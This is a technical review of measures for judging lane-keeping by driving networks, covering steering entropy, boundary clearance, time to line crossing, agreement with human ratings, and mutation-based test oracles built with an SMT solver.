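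Steering entropy measures how unpredictable the steering is. The original version, from 1999, extrapolates each angle from the three before it and records the prediction error. It sorts the errors into nine bins, whose widths depend on how large the errors were in a baseline drive, and computes

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{9} p_k \log_9 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of errors in bin *k*. The result has no unit. It is 0 if every error falls into the same bin and 1 if the errors spread evenly across all nine. Smooth steering is easy to extrapolate and scores low, while jerky corrections score high. A car that weaves in a slow, regular rhythm also steers predictably, so entropy can miss it. And because the bins come from a baseline, the measure compares one drive with another. For a mutant, the unmodified model's laps could supply that baseline.

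### Distance and time to the edge

Cross-track error does not take account of how much room the car has. Minimum boundary clearance does, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, used it in July 2026 to compare controllers in bad weather. For a lane of width *w* and a car of width $w_v$, the clearance in frame *i* is

$$c_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w_v)-|e_i|$$

in metres, and the measure is the smallest value in the run. A negative value means that the car crossed the line. On a lane of constant width, this ranks runs exactly as maximum cross-track error does. The difference appears when widths vary, because the same drift leaves less room on a narrow road.

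The formula assumes the car always points straight along the lane. When a 4.5-metre car turns five degrees away from the lane's direction, its front corner reaches about 19 cm further out. Yang and colleagues' controller accounts for this when it calculates a steering angle, but their evaluation measure does not, so a corner of the car could be over the line while the measured clearance is still slightly positive.

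Time to line crossing divides the clearance by the speed at which the car is approaching the line:

$$\text{TLC}_i = \frac{c_i}{v_i \sin\psi_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the car's speed and $\psi_i$ is the angle between its heading and the lane, counted as positive when the car is heading for that line. The result is the time left, in seconds, before the car crosses the line if it keeps drifting at the same rate. It becomes infinite whenever the car runs parallel to the line, so averaging it over a run makes little sense, and a minimum or the time spent below some limit works better. Only four papers in the survey measured the time to a line crossing. It is probably the most natural measure for predicting departures, because it has the same unit as a detection window.

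### Two runs that the measures rank differently

In two invented runs, a car 1.8 metres wide travels at 45 km/h along a straight lane 3.5 metres wide. Each run has ten frames, one second apart. In the offset run, the car stays far to one side with its wheels straight. In the weaving run, it swings from side to side across the middle of the lane, always steering back towards the middle.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
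|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset run, position (m) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Offset run, steering (°) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaving run, position (m) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Weaving run, steering (°) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both runs get the off-road label "no". Five of the continuous measures separate them as follows:

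| Measure | Offset run | Weaving run | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-track error (m) | 0.80 | 0.20 | Weaving |
| Minimum boundary clearance (m) | 0.03 | 0.45 | Weaving |
| Standard deviation of lateral position (m) | 0.01 | 0.30 | Offset |
| Standard deviation of steering angle (°) | 0.00 | 0.74 | Offset |
| Mean continuity error (°) | 0.00 | 1.00 | Offset |

The offset run does better on three of the five measures, but all three respond to the same weaving, so adding a fourth of that kind would not strengthen the case for it.

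Judged by time to line crossing, the offset run is safer than the weaving run, as long as nothing disturbs it. The offset car comes within 3 cm of the line, but it drifts outwards at only 1 cm per second, so it always has at least three seconds left. The weaving car moves outwards at 0.4 metres per second as it passes the middle of the lane, 0.85 metres from touching the line, which leaves 2.1 seconds. But if a gust or a bad steering command turned both cars one degree outwards, the offset car would cross the line in about 0.14 seconds, while the weaving car would take two seconds even at the end of a swing.

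The reversal rate depends on the gap, which is the smallest swing counted as a reversal. The weaving car's steering swings through two degrees every two seconds, which gives 30 reversals a minute with a gap of 1.5 degrees and none with a gap of 2.5 degrees.

### Bends and necessary steering

Any steering on a straight road is a correction, but most steering measures don't separate corrections from the steering needed to follow a bend. A car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres needs about three degrees of steering to follow a bend with a 50-metre radius. If it spends half a lap on such bends, all to the left, and the other half on straights, its steering angle has a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees even if it makes no mistakes, which is twice the figure for the weaving run.

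Even gentle bends have a large effect on human drivers' steering and lane position. In *Identifying cognitive distraction using steering wheel reversal rates*, Kountouriotis, Spyridakos and colleagues (2016) had 16 people drive straights and 750-metre bends in a simulator. Reversals of at least 2.5 degrees rose from 1.1 a minute on the straights to 11.6 on the bends. The standard deviation of lateral position rose from 12.7 to 20.0 cm, an increase three times the alcohol benchmark. Steering entropy did not differ significantly between the two, plausibly because a long, steady bend is easy to extrapolate.

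Drug researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out bends, and *Driving performance and ocular activity following acute administration of 10 mg methylphenidate* analyses only straight stretches. Doing the same for a lane-keeping model would discard the places where it is most likely to fail. It is better to compare two models on the same stretch of road, so that both need the same basic steering. Indicators of understeer and oversteer directly compare a model's steering with what the bend requires.

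More steering can also mean better control. When Kountouriotis and colleagues' drivers counted backwards in sevens, they weaved less than in normal driving, but their small steering reversals and steering entropy increased. The extra movements might have been careful fine-tuning or random wobbles that needed correcting, and the data weren't enough to tell which. Markkula and Engström report the same pattern from earlier studies, but found that steering and weaving increase together under visual distraction. NHTSA found that steering entropy responded to visual load but not to a memory task, so even in human drivers the effect of mental tasks on steering entropy isn't consistent. A rise in steering activity is hard to interpret without also measuring lane position.

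### Frame rate and window length

Any measure that compares successive frames depends on the time between them. If a wheel turns steadily at 10 degrees per second, the mean continuity error is 1 degree at 10 frames per second and 0.5 degrees at 20. The best network in Chen and colleagues' study scored 0.27 degrees in the Udacity simulator, which ran at 10 frames per second, and 0.77 degrees on highway recordings made at 20. At those rates, the scores correspond to steering speeds of 2.7 and 15.4 degrees per second. The steering was therefore almost six times as fast on the highway recordings, though the score was only about three times as high. The ratio of speeds could be larger still, because the team also reduced the simulator images to two per second for at least part of its work.

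Dividing by Δ*t* fixes this for smooth movements but amplifies noise. At 15 frames a second, a one-centimetre error in a single frame's position causes a tolerable error of 0.15 m/s in lateral speed, but an error of up to 100 m/s³ in lateral jerk. At 30 frames a second, the jerk error can reach 800 m/s³. Jerk computed from raw positions is nearly useless without smoothing, and the choice of filter can affect the result as much as the driving does.

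The frame rate may also change during a run. Jahangirova and colleagues noted that their frame rate depended on the computer, and they computed speeds from the average time per frame. If the rate fell from 15 to 10 frames a second on a stretch with demanding scenery, a steadily turning wheel would appear to turn 50% faster there.

Position measures barely depend on the sampling rate, which is why human studies can record at anything from 4 to 30 frames a second. They depend more on the length of driving each value covers. *On-the-road driving performance after use of the antihistamines mequitazine and l-mequitazine* computes the standard deviation for successive 5-km segments, about three minutes of driving each, and combines them by taking the square root of their pooled variance, so slow changes in a driver's preferred position from one segment to the next don't count as weaving. The mind-wandering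 study uses ten-second windows, which also exclude drifts too slow to show up within ten seconds. Values from the two methods aren't comparable with each other or with a standard deviation taken over a whole lap.

### Speed and grip

A given error is more dangerous at higher speed, but most of the formulas omit speed. A car half a metre from the line and pointing two degrees towards it crosses the line in 3.2 seconds at 16 km/h and in 1.1 seconds at 48 km/h, the lowest and highest speeds in Jahangirova and colleagues' version of the simulator. Its cross-track error and steering angle could be the same at both speeds. Time to line crossing accounts for speed most directly of the measures described here.

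Measures of position and steering do not include grip, the friction between tyre and road. The tightest bend a car can take depends on this friction and on the car's speed. With the friction values in Yang and colleagues' simulations, a car could take an 80-metre bend at up to 90 km/h on a dry road but only 45 km/h on snow. The three controllers they tested without a car ahead performed almost identically on dry and wet roads, with mean errors of two to three centimetres and average minimum clearances of at least 0.65 metres. On snow, two of them left the lane at every speed above the lowest. Their position records from dry and wet roads would not have predicted this. These controllers calculated their steering from a known position and a model of the car. A camera-based network might give more warning, but the same friction limits would apply.

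### Averages and runs that end early

A mean can hide a moment when the car nearly leaves the road. Suppose a car drives on a 5.8-metre road for a minute, staying 0.1 metres from its line except for one second at 1.9 metres, where it nearly leaves the road. Its mean cross-track error is 0.13 metres, the same as if it had stayed 0.13 metres from its line throughout. Its standard deviation of lateral position is 0.23 metres, lower than the 0.30 metres of the weaving run, in which the car never came near the edge.

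The maximum captures the swing, but it depends on a single frame, so one logging error can ruin it. It also tends to grow with the length of the run. For this reason, *Driving and Multitasking* reports two values, each per minute. The number of changes in heading measures consistency, and the greatest distance from the ideal position measures safety.

Averages are misleading when failed runs stop early. On snow, Yang and colleagues' basic controller completed 6 of its 18 runs and had a mean lateral error of 0.06 metres. The adaptive version, which recognised snow and slowed down, completed all 18 with a mean error of 0.20 metres. These averages are not comparable because the basic controller's failed runs ended when the car left the lane. Its average therefore covered mostly the easy driving before the first difficult bend, while the adaptive controller's covered the whole route. Minimum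 boundary clearance ranked the two correctly, at −0.07 metres for the basic controller and 0.18 metres for the adaptive one. Averaging only over stretches of road that both cars completed would also remove the bias, but it would leave out the bends where one of them failed.

SAE International has since extended its work on measurement from human drivers to automated ones with *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a recommended practice. Testers can apply its metrics to single scenarios or combine them over a period of driving on the road. Combining them brings back the problem of averages, because a long period of ordinary driving can outweigh a few seconds near the edge.

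## Whether the measures agree with human ratings

The measures disagree about whether the weaving car or the offset car in the example above drove better, so researchers need an outside reference to check them against. Road departures are a poor reference for good models because those models seldom leave the road. People can rate any stretch of driving, even uneventful ones, and several teams have used their ratings instead.

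### Clips from a good and a weakened model

Jahangirova and colleagues collected human ratings to test the 26 measures they had kept from their survey. They had DAVE-2 drive each of the three Udacity tracks, along with one mutant made for that track. They made the Lake Track and Jungle Track mutants by adding random noise to 3% of the network's weights, and the Mountain Track mutant by blocking the effect of 3% of the network's neurons. The mutants drove visibly worse even when they did not crash.

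The team cut the recordings into clips of 10 to 15 seconds, because shorter clips gave too little context in a pilot and longer ones risked mixing good and bad driving. Each of the 12 questionnaires, four per track, contained five clips of the good model, five of the mutant, and one of the mutant crashing or leaving the road, which served as an attention check. The team discarded the answers of anyone who did not give that clip the lowest score.

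The team recruited the 63 raters through personal contacts. All were students or postdocs with a driving licence. They rated each clip on a five-point scale from "very low" to "excellent", and between three and ten people answered each questionnaire. After dropping two questionnaires with little agreement between raters, the team had 96 clips left: 33 from Lake Track, 21 from Jungle Track and 42 from Mountain Track.

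For each measure, they then calculated Pearson's correlation with the average rating:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar{m})(s_i-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar{m})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the measure's value for clip *i* and $s_i$ is the clip's average rating. A correlation of −1 means ratings fall in a straight line as the measure rises, and 0 means no linear relation. The table gives the most relevant results. An asterisk marks correlations the team counted as statistically significant.

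| Measure | Lake | Jungle | Mountain | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-track error | −0.75* | −0.43* | −0.69* | −0.64* |
| Maximum cross-track error | −0.70* | −0.07 | −0.64* | −0.47* |
| Standard deviation of lateral position | −0.60* | −0.06 | −0.37* | +0.38* |
| Standard deviation of steering angle | −0.67* | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.23* |
| Mean steering speed | +0.60* | +0.33 | −0.31* | +0.24* |
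| Standard deviation of braking | −0.44* | −0.57* | −0.17 | −0.34* |
| Number of line crossings | −0.39* | −0.56* | −0.75* | −0.54* |

Mean cross-track error has the strongest overall correlation with the human ratings, stronger even than the count of line crossings. It accounts for 41% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation), which is a good result for such a simple measure, though it leaves more than half unexplained.

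The steering measures agreed less well with the human ratings. Steering variability matched them closely on Lake Track but only weakly elsewhere. Large steering movements are probably mistakes on Lake Track, but a car needs them to follow the bends of Jungle Track.

Clips with a higher mean steering speed got better ratings on Lake Track (+0.60) but worse ratings on Mountain Track (−0.31). The difference is too large to put down to chance, though the different kind of mutant on Mountain Track may have contributed. The definition of steering speed may matter too. Jahangirova and colleagues don't say whether they dropped its sign. If they kept it, left and right movements cancel, and the mean depends only on the first and last angles in the clip. Either way, a tester could not use this measure on a new track without first finding out whether faster steering there goes with better or worse ratings.

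*Modelling the Intrusive feelings of advanced driver assistance systems* (2018) describes a small study of lane-keeping assistance in a real car, with results nearly the reverse of the Udacity study's. A score computed from the car's logs correlated with drivers' ratings at 0.92 for steering stability and 0.88 for the stability of the car's motion, but at a non-significant 0.62 for lane keeping. With only 11 highway runs, the difference could easily be noise. Still, steering measures may have agreed weakly with ratings in the Udacity study partly because its raters watched video, where they could see the car's position but couldn't feel it jerk.

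### How much weight the correlations can bear

The raters did not agree closely with each other. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often two raters give the same score, $P_o$, with how often they would by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

On the nine questionnaires with acceptable agreement, kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4, which researchers usually call "fair". If raters used all five scores equally often, they would agree 20% of the time by chance, and these kappas would mean that two raters gave a clip the same score 36% to 52% of the time. Kappa is a strict measure here because it counts a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Disagreement also adds noise to the average ratings, which tends to push correlations towards zero, so the low agreement is not a reason to think that −0.64 overstates the relationship.

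Other features of the study could have made the correlation too strong. The team reports excluding the attention-check clips, which show the car going off the road, but that would leave at most 40 clips for Mountain Track, and the analysis used 42. At least two off-road clips therefore seem to have stayed in. These clips have large cross-track errors and almost certainly the lowest ratings, so a few of them can noticeably strengthen a correlation without adding any evidence about driving that stays on the road.

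A larger problem is that all 96 clips come from only six models, a good one and a weakened one for each of three tracks. If raters could tell the good model from the weakened one, any measure that differs between them will correlate with the ratings, even if the raters didn't notice what it measures. Calculating correlations separately for each model's clips would be a stricter test, but the published correlations combine clips from both models.

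Testing 26 measures on each track and on all tracks together would produce about five significant results by chance. The team found 51, so most of the pattern is real, but individual results are less certain. A standard correction for the number of measures divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 26, giving about 0.002. Mean and maximum cross-track error meet this stricter threshold on all tracks together, on Lake Track and on Mountain Track. Steering variability and steering speed do not meet it on all tracks together, and no measure meets it on Jungle Track. Jungle Track has only 21 clips, so the 95% confidence interval for mean cross-track error there is wide, from about zero to −0.73.

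The 26 measures overlap, so they are not 26 separate pieces of evidence. The team ran a principal component analysis, which replaces overlapping measures with a smaller number of uncorrelated combinations, on 23 of them. Eight combinations captured 90% of the variation, and the first alone captured 39%.

### The positive correlation for weaving

The standard deviation of lateral position correlates negatively with ratings on every track, but the overall correlation is +0.38. Taken alone, the overall correlation would suggest that people preferred more weaving.

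Pooling clips from different tracks can produce such a reversal. Suppose raters give lower ratings to clips with more weaving within each track, but the car weaves more on the wide Mountain Track than on the narrow Jungle Track, and raters generally prefer the Mountain Track clips. More weaving could then go with higher ratings across all clips.

Two details in the same table make a lost minus sign more likely. First, mean and maximum cross-track error should also be larger on a track where the car swings more, yet their overall correlations are clearly negative. Second, the average of the three tracks' correlations, weighted by number of clips, is −0.38, which is the printed value with the opposite sign. That match could be a coincidence, since a pooled correlation needn't equal the weighted average. For steering variability, for example, the weighted average is −0.40 and the pooled correlation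 is −0.23.

Jahangirova and colleagues had already reported +0.38, with the same three track figures, in a technical report of September 2020. If it is a misprint, the error was already in their draft before the conference paper was typeset. Only the clip-by-clip data could show whether it is one. Until then, the figures for individual tracks are the ones to use, and they suggest that raters dislike weaving, strongly on Lake Track and hardly at all on Jungle Track.

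### Safety ratings and the off-road label

*How does simulation-based testing for self-driving cars match human perception?* (Birchler, Kombarabettu Mohammed et al., 2024) compared human judgements with the off-road label itself. Fifty people, mostly computer scientists, watched cars in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA. Each person watched on a screen, then through a virtual-reality headset from outside the car, and then from the driver's seat. In each setting they rated one drive without obstacles and one with them, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). They later repeated the CARLA drives while controlling the car's speed but not its steering.

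The team reports each difference as the probability that a randomly chosen rating from one group is higher than a randomly chosen one from another group, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Probability that the first gets the safer rating | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Passed against failed the off-road test | 0.66 | < 0.001 |
| Failed drives: without against with obstacles | 0.71 | < 0.001 |
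| Passed drives: without against with obstacles | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| With against without speed control | 0.60 | 0.013 |
| With against without headset | 0.47 | 0.16 |

People rated drives that stayed on the road as safer, but the ratings for the two groups overlapped a lot. Among drives that left the road, the presence of obstacles made a bigger difference to the ratings than passing or failing did across all drives. The raters' comments suggest this was because the car often hit an obstacle when obstacles were present. Raters distinguished between running onto grass and running into a barrier, which an off-road label counts as the same failure.

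People also gave higher ratings when they controlled the car's speed, though this may be partly because they slowed the car down and so made the drive safer. The *p*-values are probably too small, because the same 50 people each gave many ratings and all watched the same few roads.

Some comments show that a participant's rating of a drive differed from its label. One participant rated a drive as safe although the car left the road at the end, because "there was no object it bumped into". Another also chose "safe" but noted that the wheels had been in the grass. A third noticed that the car had nearly left the road a few times and gave a neutral rating. In one of the team's examples, a car in the CARLA simulator drives through a red light and passes the test because it stays in its lane.

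### A trained judge for recorded driving

More recent work on human ratings has moved from lane keeping to city traffic, where the usual measure is a rule-based score. One such score, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, combines checks for collisions and road departures with terms for progress, lane keeping and comfort. Its lane-keeping rule fails a car that stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained human drivers break this rule in 13% of the scenes in one standard test set, often for a good reason such as passing a stopped vehicle. A large cross-track error may therefore be good driving in traffic, although it is nearly always a mistake on an empty Udacity track.

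In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (June 2026) tried to supply the missing context with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. For each scene, the model uses camera frames and a map to select the relevant rules from a set of seven. Ordinary code then computes the scores for those rules and combines them. If a car crosses the centre line to get round a stopped truck, the model can leave out the lane-keeping rule but keep the collision rule.

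Sun and colleagues tested how well the resulting score separates reasonable from unreasonable driving. They report AUC, which is the AUROC described earlier, expressed as a percentage, so guessing gives 50. The larger version of DriveJudge reached 78.90, against 57.67 for the rule-based score. Simple accuracy would be misleading because 76.7% of the test clips were reasonable, so a judge that approved every clip would have that same accuracy. GPT-5.4, without special training, had an accuracy of 76.71% at one threshold, but its AUC was 48.59.

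Human annotators provided the reference labels by answering yes or no to whether the driving in each clip followed reasonable practice in that situation. The dataset description does not report how often annotators agreed. The drivers in the clips are people, not neural networks, and the test set contains 1,083 clips.

The comparison favours DriveJudge in two ways. Sun and colleagues picked clips in which human driving had received a low rule-based score, so the rules were bound to do badly. They also trained DriveJudge on answers to the same question about other clips. Before training, it scored 56.13, slightly below the rules alone. The rules did help, since a model trained to give a score directly reached only 68.67, while the smaller version of DriveJudge reached 77.95.

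A second test measured how often each method chose the human-preferred path from two possible paths for the same scene. DriveJudge did so in 82.83% of pairs and the rule-based score in 56.50%. The preference labels came from Song and colleagues' dataset. Sun and colleagues say GPT-4 produced the labels and humans checked them, but Song and colleagues say their paper's main author labelled the whole test set by hand and GPT-5 labelled only part of the training set. Song and colleagues did not measure agreement with a second rater. Sun and colleagues removed 304 of the 1,166 test pairs as too ambiguous, so the 82.83% is the rate of agreement with one expert on the clearer cases.

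Each pair includes the path that a human driver actually took, so always choosing that path gives a simple baseline. In the original test set, the human path is labelled as better in 912 pairs, or 78%. The baseline would therefore have beaten Song and colleagues' own trained judge, which scored 76%, although the judge's input did not identify the human path. In the reduced set, a measure of distance from the human path scored 70.53%. This is presumably the share of pairs in which the human path is labelled as better, since its distance from itself is zero. DriveJudge scored 12 points higher than that, which is less than half its lead over the rule-based score.

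Closer agreement with human ratings made little difference to how driving systems ranked. Sun and colleagues scored eight path-planning networks with both methods. DriveJudge gave every network a higher score, but the order stayed the same except that two neighbouring networks swapped places.

Waymo's trained raters use a finer scale, described in *WOD-E2E* (2025). They start each path at 10 points and deduct points for faults, and a safe and feasible path scores at least 6. This fixed threshold for "safe" is an advantage over a scale that runs from "very low" to "excellent". Song and colleagues object that the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear without a public scoring guide.

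### Ratings and later failures

None of these studies tested whether badly rated driving leads to more departures from the road. A rater may mark down a car for a slow, regular weave that it could keep up without leaving the road. A rater may also approve of the offset car in the earlier example, which drives smoothly with 3 cm to spare, because a gap that small is hard to judge on a video. DriveJudge's annotators answered a question about good practice, and a driver can break good practice many times without an accident, for example by cutting a corner through the opposite lane.

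A measure can therefore agree well with ratings and still be a poor predictor. If it correlates with ratings at *a*, and ratings correlate with later failure at *b*, the correlation *c* between the measure and failure can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; c \;\le\; ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The correlation between mean cross-track error and human ratings, *a*, is −0.64. If ratings predicted failure fairly well, with a correlation *b* of −0.5, then the correlation between cross-track error and failure, *c*, could be anything from −0.35 to +0.99. Together, *a* and *b* would guarantee that a larger cross-track error goes with more failures only if *b* were below about −0.77.

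## Setting thresholds that detect weakened models

Human ratings are noisy, and someone has to watch every clip. Mutants, which are deliberately damaged copies of a model, offer another reference for driving-quality measures, because testers have good reason to expect them to drive worse, even when they stay on the road. Jahangirova and colleagues used mutants to turn their measures into a test oracle that can fail a run even if the car doesn't crash or leave the road.

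### From measures to a pass-or-fail rule

The team divides the track into sectors, computes every measure in each sector, and gives each measure a threshold. A sector *x* passes only if all *n* measures stay within their thresholds:

$$O(x) = \big(m_1(x)\le t_1\big)\wedge\dots\wedge\big(m_n(x)\le t_n\big)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The formula is for measures that rise as driving gets worse. For measures that fall, the inequality is reversed. A sector fails if any one value is bad, so smooth braking can't make up for a wide swing towards the edge.

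The thresholds come from the unmodified model *D*, on the assumption that it drives well. If the oracle must never fail that model, each threshold has to be at least as high as the model's worst value in any sector. Raising it further would only let more mutants through, so the best threshold is exactly the worst value over the set of sectors *X*:

$$t_i^* = \max_{x\in X} m_i^{D}(x)$$

The paper illustrates this with two sectors and three unnamed measures:

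| Model and sector | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $m_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, sector 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Unmodified model, sector 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Mutant, sector 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Mutant, sector 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

1. The unmodified model's worst values give thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.
2. In sector 1, the mutant exceeds the thresholds for $m_1$ (1.5) and $m_3$ (1.4), so the sector fails.
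3. In sector 2, all three of the mutant's values are within the thresholds, so the sector passes.
4. A mutant counts as caught, or "killed" in the language of mutation testing, if it fails at least one sector. This one is caught.

Either $m_1$ or $m_3$ would have caught the mutant alone, and $m_2$ adds nothing.

One threshold covers the whole track, so it has to be high enough for the hardest sector. The mutant's $m_2$ in sector 1 could have doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 without raising an alarm, because the unmodified model reached 0.6 in sector 2. On a real track, weaving on a straight could go undetected in the same way because the threshold has to allow for a sharp bend. Separate thresholds for each sector would avoid this, but setting them would require many more laps, and they would apply only to that track.

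### Allowing some false alarms

A single atypical sector can push a threshold so high that few mutants exceed it. Jahangirova and colleagues therefore let the oracle fail the unmodified model in a fraction ε of the sectors. The formula for the worst value is then no longer enough to set the thresholds, because they also depend on which sectors the model is allowed to fail.

They leave this choice to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. Each of the *N* sectors gets a switch $s_k$, which is 1 if the unmodified model must pass there and 0 if it may fail:

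$$s_k\, m_i^{D}(x_k)\le t_i \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{N}s_k=\lceil(1-\varepsilon)N\rceil$$

Setting a switch to 0 reduces its condition to $0 \le t_i$, which any positive threshold meets. The solver must satisfy all these conditions and as many optional ones as possible. Each optional condition requires an alarm for one mutant in one sector.

With ε = 0.5, the oracle may fail the unmodified model in one of the example's two sectors. Allowing a failure in sector 1 lowers the first threshold to 0.4, which triggers no further alarm for the mutant. Allowing a failure in sector 2 instead lowers the second threshold to 0.3 and the third to 0.4, and the mutant then fails both sectors. The solver selects the second option because it produces two alarms for the mutant instead of one.

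But the extra alarm does not justify the trade-off. The oracle had already detected the mutant in sector 1, and in sector 2 the mutant drives at least as well as the unmodified model on every measure (0.2 against 0.4, 0.6 against 0.6, and 0.5 against 0.9). The solver counts the alarm as correct only because a mutant was driving, since it optimises for distinguishing mutants from the original model, which is not quite the same as detecting bad driving.

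### How the team chose the measures

The human ratings removed only one of the 26 measures, maximum speed, which did not correlate significantly with ratings on any track. The team also set aside the counts of crashes and line crossings, since those already mark the worst driving. It ranked the remaining 23 using the eight components from its principal component analysis. Each measure's score is

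$$VS_i = \sum_{k=1}^{8}|a_{ik}|\,\lambda_k$$

where $a_{ik}$ is the coefficient of measure *i* in component *k*, and $\lambda_k$ is the share of variation that the component captures. An oracle of size *n* uses the *n* highest-scoring measures. The last column below gives each measure's correlation with ratings on Lake Track, where the team tested the oracles. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

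| Rank | Measure | Score | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard deviation of braking | 0.1917 | −0.44* |
| 2 | Maximum cross-track error | 0.1887 | −0.70* |
| 3 | Mean braking | 0.1868 | −0.40* |
| 4 | Standard deviation of speed | 0.1805 | +0.22 |
| 5 | Maximum acceleration | 0.1773 | +0.32 |
| 6 | Standard deviation of lateral position | 0.1758 | −0.60* |
| 7 | Minimum acceleration | 0.1744 | +0.53* |
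| 8 | Standard deviation of steering angle | 0.1744 | −0.67* |
| 22 | Mean cross-track error | 0.1293 | −0.75* |

Mean cross-track error matched the ratings best but came second to last. Jahangirova and colleagues explain that the analysis puts only one of two correlated measures near the top. But ordinary principal component analysis doesn't do this, because it gives two identical measures the same coefficients in every component that captures any variation, and so the same score.

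The score itself is a likelier explanation. Suppose the team first scaled all measures to the same variance, which is usual and fits the narrow range of scores. A measure whose variation is spread evenly over the components can then score almost 0.20. One that exactly follows the largest component, which captures 39% of the variation, scores only $\sqrt{0.39/23}$, or 0.13. Mean cross-track error scored about the same, so it could rank low and still closely follow the main pattern in the data. The team warns that the ranking can't show which measures are good indicators of driving quality, and that other selections might work equally well.

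Steering variability ranked eighth, tied with minimum acceleration to four decimal places, so under the stated rule no oracle of up to seven measures includes a steering measure. The team tried oracles of up to ten measures, which would have included steering variability, and saw no improvement after seven.

Steering may still have had an indirect effect. The simulator slows the car when it steers harder, so speed and braking partly reflect steering. The same measures could work less well on a car that controls its speed independently of steering.

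The thresholds also depend on whether a higher or lower value counts as worse, which isn't obvious for every measure. Clips with more variable speed got slightly better ratings on Lake Track but clearly worse ones on Mountain Track. The paper doesn't list which direction it used for each measure.

Jahangirova gives a simpler account in the abstract of a March 2025 keynote, *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*. According to the abstract, the team found the metrics "most strongly correlated with human judgment" and built the oracles from those. The published method differs, since none of the oracles uses the measure with the strongest correlation. The abstract mentions no new experiments.

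### The experiment with 100 mutants

Jahangirova and colleagues used two tools to make 50 mutants of DAVE-2 and 50 of Chauffeur, another steering network, which had done well in a Udacity competition. DeepMutation++ damages a network after training, for example by altering 1%, 3% or 5% of its weights or neurons, and it produced 24 mutants of each model. DeepCrime introduces faults into the training process, and it produced 26 of each. When a DeepCrime fault had an adjustable strength, the team searched for a setting that did not make the car crash.

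All the mutants drove on Lake Track. The team removed 39 that crashed or crossed a line (22 of DAVE-2 and 17 of Chauffeur), because a simpler rule would already catch them. It set the thresholds with the remaining 28 mutants of DAVE-2 and tested them on the remaining 33 of Chauffeur. Testing on a second model is a strength, since thresholds that work only for the model used to set them would be of little use.

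The percentages in the paper imply a lap of 28 sectors. In each cell below, the first number is how many of those sectors the oracle marked as failed while the unmodified Chauffeur drove, and the second is how many of the 33 mutants it detected. The columns show how many false alarms the team allowed on DAVE-2 when setting the thresholds.

| Measures in the oracle | None allowed | 1 allowed | 2 allowed | 3 allowed |
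|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 16 | 2 / 33 |
| 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 16 | 2 / 33 |
| 4 | 7 / 33 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 16 | 2 / 33 |
| 5 | 10 / 33 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 21 | 2 / 33 |
| 6 | 11 / 33 | 0 / 18 | 2 / 33 | 12 / 33 |
| 7 | 11 / 33 | 0 / 24 | 3 / 33 | 2 / 33 |

The paper highlights an oracle with only two measures, braking variability and maximum cross-track error, which caught all 33 mutants with false alarms in 7% of sectors. It also highlights the best seven-measure oracle without false alarms, which caught 24 mutants (73%). Other settings in the table did much worse. With no false alarms allowed on DAVE-2, the oracles with four to seven measures marked the unmodified Chauffeur as failing in 25% to 39% of sectors, and one six-measure oracle did so in 43%.

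Maximum cross-track error seems to account for much of the small oracles' ability to detect mutants. With two false alarms allowed, an oracle using only braking variability detected one mutant, and adding maximum cross-track error raised that to 16.

### Sectors and mutants are different units

The 7% false-alarm rate is a share of sectors, while the 100% detection rate is a share of mutants, and a mutant counts as caught if it fails just one of its 28 sectors. By that standard, the two-measure oracle would also flag the unmodified Chauffeur, which fails two sectors. Every setting in the table that catches all 33 mutants also fails the unmodified model in at least one sector.

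Random alarms alone would catch most of the mutants. An alarm that went off at random in 2 of every 28 sectors would go off at least once on 87% of laps, catching about 29 of the 33 mutants. At a false alarm rate of 25%, it would catch practically all of them. To show that the two-measure oracle does better than chance, the team would need to report how many sectors each mutant failed, so that readers could compare those counts with the unmodified model's two.

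The settings without false alarms are better evidence. The seven-measure oracle passed the unmodified Chauffeur in all 28 sectors and failed 24 of its mutants in at least one sector, which is hard to explain by chance. But this result comes from one healthy model and apparently one lap. If sectors were independent, seeing no false alarms in 28 of them would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 10% per sector.

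### Why the false alarms jumped

Without an allowance for false alarms, each threshold is DAVE-2's worst value. Adding a measure therefore leaves the other thresholds unchanged, so the false alarms can be traced to individual measures. The first three measures produced no false alarms. The fourth, speed variability, added seven, maximum acceleration added three, and the standard deviation of lateral position added one.

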